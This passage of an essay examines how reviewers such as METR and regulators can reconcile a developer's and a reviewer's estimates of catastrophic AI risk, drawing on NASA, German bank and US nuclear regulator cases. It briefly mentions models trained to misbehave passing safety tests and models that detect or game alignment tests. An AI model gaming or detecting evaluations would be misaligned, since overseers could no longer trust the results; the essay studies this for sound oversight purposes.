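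An organization can change the threshold as well as the estimate. Feynman described how NASA certified the turbine blades in the Shuttle's engines. The original rule required test parts to have run for twice the certified time without failing, and aviation regulators count a crack as a failure. After cracks appeared, NASA set the limit at the shortest running time at which anyone had found one, and then argued that only a complete break counted as a failure. A reviewer could list every change a developer has made to its definitions and check whether the old definition would have blocked a release.

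The last test is for one-sided follow-up, in which staff recheck alarming results but accept reassuring ones. METR found an example in Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. Suppose a team has 50 alarming and 50 reassuring results, and 10% of each are mistaken. If it rechecks only the alarming ones, it will correct five mistakes and report 45 alarming and 55 reassuring results, without anyone lying. The reviewer can count how many results of each kind the team rechecked, or recheck a random sample without knowing the original results.

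### Evidence against a simple incentive story

Some AI developers' leaders and staff warn in public that AI could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, has put the chance that things go very badly with AI at 25%, and a researcher there has put the chance that it could kill all humans above 10%. They wouldn't give such warnings if developers always understated risk to protect sales.

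Amodei also points to decisions that cost Anthropic money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's examples, which include supporting California's SB 53, delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological information aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz didn't think any of them was a scheme, but thought other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

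Such decisions are stronger evidence that a company is careful when a less careful company would have made them less often. If a careful company would delay a model like Mythos 60% of the time and a careless one would do so 30% of the time, perhaps for commercial reasons, the delay doubles the odds that the company is careful. Several such independent decisions would add up to fairly good evidence.

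Incentives can also push estimates upwards. Warnings of catastrophe imply that a company's technology is powerful, which may attract investors and staff. The warnings can also build support for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. A company selling shares has a legal reason to list every serious risk it can think of, because investors can sue over any it leaves out. High public estimates are therefore weaker evidence of candour than they first appear.

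Having a developer's team rate a rival's equally capable model would help show whether the developer understates the risk from its own products. The figures its leaders give for AI in general don't settle this, because a company that understates its own risk could still warn loudly about future systems and its rivals, and so give the same figures as an honest company.

### Testing the reviewer

Reviewers should face the same tests. Gyges, who criticises METR's social ties and lack of authority, also objects to its funding. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of models, which Gyges argues could be worth millions of dollars. METR split off from a nonprofit that had received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient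 Giving paid for. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from assessing Anthropic, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would be cheap and useful. Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to check a company with thousands. That is a fair concern about what METR might miss, but it isn't evidence of bias.

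These ties give METR a motive to be gentle, though they don't prove that it has been. METR has published harsh criticism of Anthropic's arguments, which a captured reviewer would be less likely to do. But it has also accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating each time, which is the part most readers remember.

If ties to Anthropic affect METR's judgement, METR should be more lenient with Anthropic than with Google or Meta when the evidence is equally strong. Outsiders can't check this using METR's 2026 pilot with four developers, because METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR could still rate anonymised dossiers privately, alongside academics who don't need access to any developer. If METR rated the risk lower than the academics did for all the companies, its dependence on access in general, or a different prior, would be a likelier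 explanation than its ties to Anthropic.

Another test would compare reviews that a company could block with reviews that it couldn't. METR has worked under both arrangements, but its newer agreements usually gave it better access as well as more freedom to publish, so a harsher review might simply reflect better evidence. To isolate the effect of the veto, METR would need to write down its findings before learning whether the company could block them.

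Reviewers can gain from alarm too. An organisation that exists to study catastrophic AI risk would find it harder to raise money if the risk turned out to be negligible, and its staff may have chosen the work because they were already worried. A security blog post, flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, accuses METR of presenting an old kind of failure as something new. It recommends deciding, before reading the results, what evidence would change your mind. This would guard against bias in either direction.

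One critic considers METR too close to the companies, and another thinks it exaggerates. That doesn't show METR is balanced, because both could be right about different reports.

### Deliberate misstatement and sincere belief

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to keep its funding by assuring the government of success, or its managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Under either explanation, management would give the same figure, and that figure would follow incentives.

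People can also reach a convenient conclusion without noticing. They tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, which leaves the same traces as deliberate selection. In a large organisation, the final figure may be one that nobody chose. If engineers estimate 2%, and each of three layers of management passes on a figure a little under 40% of the one it received, the public figure will be 0.1%. Each manager might consider their adjustment reasonable.

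The German banks show how hard it is to tell whether an estimate follows incentives. They underestimated risk most on new loans, where supervisors were less likely to notice. They didn't reduce their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system, as a crude cheat might have done. But a bank could also accumulate low estimates unintentionally, because it offers the best terms to the companies its model happens to overrate and so lends most to them.

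Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but doubt that it is the whole explanation, because banks charged the same company more interest where their default estimates were lower. This suggests that the banks knew about the risk. However, the researchers could calculate interest rates for only a small part of their sample, and a bank's lending and risk departments might have held different views.

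To find evidence that an estimate was deliberately understated, a reviewer needs to see how people acted on their real beliefs. A bank reveals how risky it thinks a loan is in the interest it charges. An AI developer might reveal its beliefs in how tightly it restricts internal use of a model, how much insurance it seeks, or what its staff write to each other about emergency plans. If a company publishes an estimate of 0.1% but plans internally for 2%, someone there probably doesn't believe the published figure.

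Whether the developer was lying or fooling itself hardly matters for correcting the estimate. If past figures have been too low by a factor of four, the reviewer should make the same adjustment either way. The German banks' capital requirements were likewise lower than regulators intended in either case.

Whether the team is sincerely biased or deliberately misstating its estimate matters much more for the rest of the developer's evidence. A sincere but biased team will probably hand over genuine logs, so the reviewer can use the data and reinterpret it. A team that misstates its estimate on purpose may also have altered the logs or left tests out of the inventory, so the reviewer needs records the team couldn't have changed.

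Deliberate misstatements and unwitting errors also need different remedies. Plosser and Santos cite a result from the economics of law enforcement, that people will report their own misconduct only if the expected punishment for hiding it outweighs the consequences of reporting it. Such penalties can deter deliberate misstatement but do little about errors people don't know they are making. Blind estimates and risk teams whose pay doesn't depend on a release are better suited to reducing such errors.

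Sincere optimism can be more dangerous than deliberate understatement, because a developer that secretly believes the risk is 2% may still prepare for it, while one that believes it is 0.1% has less reason to. NASA's managers let a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, fly on Challenger, and Feynman thought she may have understood the risk better than they did.

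## Reporting the causes of the gap and deciding despite what stays unexplained

After the reviewer has compared figures, read the files and tested for bias, a regulator or company board still has to decide whether the developer can release the model. To inform that decision, the reviewer should report each side's estimate before and after they shared evidence, and how much of the gap each cause explains, with the evidence for each part. The reviewer should also state what they did not see and how sure they are.

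The sample below completes the running example, with invented details. Its three factors come from asking each side for estimates with and without the private evidence.

| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| What the figures cover | The probability that the model contributes to a catastrophe in its first year on sale, with safeguards running |
| Original figures | Reviewer 2%, developer 0.1% (a factor of 20 in the odds) |
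| Figures after sharing evidence | Reviewer 0.41%, developer 0.1% (a factor of 4) |
| Private test results | A factor of 5. The reviewer rescored 200 randomly chosen transcripts and agreed with the developer's scores. |
| Weight given to the tests | A factor of 2. The developer thinks a dangerous model would pass 10% of the time, and the reviewer thinks 20%. Two of 12 models trained to misbehave passed, which fits both. |
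| Starting figures | A factor of 2, cause not identified. The developer says it would have given 0.99% before the tests but has no record from that time. |
| Not seen | Results for two abandoned versions of the model, and details of the training data |
| Confidence | 80% sure that the tests deserve a factor between 3 and 10. Evenly split on whether optimism explains the developer's starting figure. |

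The reviewer's figure would be 0.68% or 0.20% at the two ends of the range for the tests. The reviewer's best single figure for a decision is still 0.41%, because it already accounts for this uncertainty by using the average of the pass rates the reviewer considers possible.

METR's reviews contain many of these entries, though in words. Jurkovic and colleagues opened their review by calling it "relatively lightweight" and disclosing that Anthropic could have vetoed it. In its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) listed public and nonpublic evidence separately and noted which measurements it had not made specifically for that review.

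METR published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. It recommended the original to readers because that review assessed the report as METR had first received it. Publishing both lets readers see how Anthropic's later changes affected METR's opinion.

### Why part of the gap may have no identifiable cause

The last factor of 2 in the specimen could come from an honest prior or from optimism, and asking the developer for more probabilities may never show which. One developer might honestly have started at odds of 1 to 100. Another might have started at 1 to 49, like the reviewer, but its staff's hopes for the product led them to halve those odds without noticing.

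If both then follow Bayes' rule and read the tests the same way, both will estimate 0.99% before the tests, 0.1% after a clean result and about 15% after an alarming one. They will also give the same forecast for every future test and the same answer to every hypothetical question, because they use the same starting odds and likelihood ratios.

A reviewer's questions can reveal a bias that makes a developer's answers inconsistent, but not one that shaped the developer's starting odds before the first calculation. They may not uncover a lie either, because the second developer sincerely believes its figure.

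Evidence from outside the answers can help distinguish bias from different priors. Suppose the reviewer considers the two explanations equally likely, then finds that the developer's teams consistently rate their own models as safer than equally dangerous rivals. If a biased developer is four times as likely to show that pattern, the probability of bias rises to 80%. The other 20% remains because a team with unusual but honest faith in its company's training methods could show the pattern too. The reviewer should publish the 80% figure. Recording the whole factor as "different priors" would be more polite, but it would imply that the reviewer had ruled out bias.

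The reviewer has read the same files as the developer, so they can stay at 0.41% without knowing whether the developer's starting point was eccentric or self-serving. If the developer can point to experience that justified starting lower, that experience is further evidence, and the reviewer should examine it. The cause of the gap matters more to the regulator, who has to decide how much weight to give the developer's 0.1%.

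### When the dispute can stay open

If the regulator allows a yearly risk of up to 0.5%, the reviewer's 0.41% and the developer's 0.1% both pass, and the regulator can approve the release without knowing why the figures differ. With a limit of 0.2%, only the developer's figure passes, so the decision depends on the residual gap. With a limit of 0.05%, both figures fail, and the gap again doesn't affect the decision.

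The regulator should set the limit before seeing either figure, so that neither side can argue for one that suits it. It should also check how easily a figure could cross the limit. If new results convinced the reviewer that a dangerous model would pass 25% of the time instead of 20%, the reviewer's figure would rise to 0.51%. That would cross the limit and block the release, whereas at 20% the regulator could have left the disagreement unresolved.

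Something similar happened with Anthropic's August 2026 report on automated research. METR and Anthropic agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so on that question they could leave their differences unresolved. But they described the speed-up slightly differently, and this mattered because the difference fell right at the company's early-warning threshold, which was a doubling. It would hardly have mattered if the threshold had been a tripling.

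### Choosing a rule when the limit falls inside the gap

If the limit is 0.2%, the regulator could adopt the reviewer's estimate of 0.41% and refuse the release. The reviewer doesn't profit from sales, and this approach would give developers a reason to share evidence that might lower the reviewer's estimate. But the reviewer can be wrong, and its higher starting figure may be no better founded than the developer's. The public would lose the benefits of any safe model whose risk the reviewer overestimated. The choice of reviewer would also become decisive, so developers would push for lenient reviewers.

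Another option is to use the range from 0.1% to 0.41%, which shows that the evidence hasn't settled the matter. Because the range straddles the 0.2% limit, the regulator has to give each end a weight to reach a decision. A weighted average is reasonable because both sides have read the same files, but it falls below the limit only if the developer's figure gets more than about two-thirds of the weight. This narrows the question to whether the developer has earned that much trust, which the tests for bias bear on directly. The weakness is that two regulators could choose different weights and neither could prove the other wrong.

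The regulator could also place the burden of proof on the developer by blocking the release until the developer persuades the reviewer that the risk is below 0.2%. That would take new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2. The developer can usually produce such evidence more easily than anyone else, and under this rule withholding it would keep the release blocked. But the regulator might demand proof that nobody could supply. More tests of the old kind won't help if a dangerous model could detect them all, and a developer can't prove that its prior was honest. The regulator should therefore say in advance what evidence it would accept.

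Finally, the regulator could permit limited deployment until specified evidence arrives. Here the evidence would be the pass rate of models trained to misbehave, and a rate just under 10% would bring the reviewer's figure below the limit. Limited deployment lets people use the model while researchers work on the point in dispute. But if the true rate is 10%, researchers would need to test about 80 such models, trained in independent ways, to make the results 20 times as likely under the developer's figure as under the reviewer's.

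Meanwhile the public would bear the risk. By the reviewer's estimate, three months of full deployment carry a risk of about 0.1%. A yearly limit of 0.2%, spread evenly, allows only 0.05% in that time, so the permission would have to restrict use enough to halve the risk. It should also lapse on a fixed date, because a developer that is already selling the model has little reason to hurry. It can't work for a model that anyone can download, since the developer couldn't recall the copies.

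Temporary permission seems the best of these rules when the developer can withdraw the model and the restrictions keep the interim risk within the limit. Otherwise, the developer should bear the burden of proof. Although delay has real drawbacks, the regulator can end a mistaken delay when better evidence arrives but may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

### How the US nuclear regulator decides

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, starts from its own risk figure and lets a plant's operator present evidence to change it. The NRC keeps its own computer models of accident risk at nuclear plants. Its *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* is meant to ensure that these models match how each plant is built and run, and the NRC has benchmarked them against the operators' separate models.

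In 2016 NRC staff considered using the operators' models instead of the agency's own, among other alternatives, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process*. This would spare the regulator from maintaining its own models but remove an independent check.

When an operator's poor performance degrades safety equipment, the NRC estimates how much this raised the yearly frequency of core damage, meaning severe damage to a reactor's fuel. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sorts the increase into four colours.

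| Colour | NRC's description | Increase in core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The NRC attaches numbers to "very low" and "low", unlike Anthropic's risk reports. The White and Yellow bands each span a factor of 10, so the NRC's and an operator's estimates can differ considerably and still give the same colour. In 2008, the NRC gave a preliminary estimate of 2.99 in a million for a loose electrical connection at the Cooper plant in Nebraska. The finding was therefore White, and to get it lowered to Green, the operator would have had to show that the estimate was about three times too high.

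A panel reviews any finding that looks worse than Green and sets a preliminary colour. The operator can then present evidence at a public conference or in writing. If it can't supply enough information in a reasonable time, the panel decides using the "best available information", which the NRC defines as accessible, applicable and ready for use. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. The operator can appeal only if it attended a conference or replied in writing. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes changes to the agency's oversight rules, so this procedure may change.

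### The V.C. Summer case

On 2 November 2022, a fuel pipe began to leak during a 24-hour test of an emergency diesel generator at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. The operator, Dominion Energy, stopped the engine after about six hours and found a crack that ran 140 degrees around the pipe. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* lists earlier cracks in the generators' fuel systems in 2003, 2014 and 2020, which Dominion had repaired one at a time without fixing the underlying weakness.

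In October 2023 the NRC gave the finding a preliminary Yellow rating. Its calculation assumed that the fault had lasted 162 days. The main danger was a fire that disrupted the normal outside power supply while the plant's second generator was also unavailable.

*Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation* (Carr, 2023), from Dominion's head of nuclear operations, gave the NRC a 263-page consultants' analysis containing information that the NRC's panel had lacked. The consultants counted backup generators and pumps meant for extreme emergencies, which Dominion's own risk model had left out. On two smaller points, they were less favourable to Dominion than the NRC was. They assumed that the fault had lasted 169 days, and that the generator would fail after six hours, whereas the NRC had allowed nine for the last part of the period.

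After a public conference in November, the NRC (2023) issued a final White rating on 28 December. According to the Associated Press' *South Carolina Nuclear Plant's Cracked Pipes Get Downgraded Warning From Nuclear Officials*, the NRC lowered the rating after Dominion showed that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency. Those hours mattered because the consultants counted the backup equipment only if the generators failed six hours after the plant lost outside power. A move from Yellow to White could reflect anything from a tiny change in the estimate to an almost hundredfold one, so the colours alone don't show how strong Dominion's evidence was.

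Private evidence seems to explain at least part of this gap, but Dominion also had a motive to look for it. Carr's consultants called an earlier calculation overly conservative, and their stated scope of work included further refinements to reduce the calculated risk. They made their changes for this case only and left Dominion's standard model as it was. An operator facing a bad rating will search for omissions that exaggerate the risk but has little reason to search for any that understate it, so preliminary ratings will probably fall more often than they rise. Newsday reports that a leader of a watchdog group thought the problem had lasted long enough to justify the more serious rating.

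The NRC doesn't always choose the lower rating when the evidence is close. In 2000 it kept a Red rating for the Indian Point 2 plant in New York, even though some assumptions put the result at the boundary with Yellow. It gave the operator ten business days to appeal.

An AI regulator could fairly easily copy the numerical bands, the public conference and the deadlines, but an independent risk model would be much harder to build. Engineers can count how often pumps and generators fail, whereas Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on alignment tests only because training taught it to game them.

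The process can also be too slow. The final V.C. Summer rating came almost 14 months after the leak, and an AI developer may replace its model sooner. If the model stays on sale while the two sides argue, a slow process favours the developer even when the reviewer turns out to be right.
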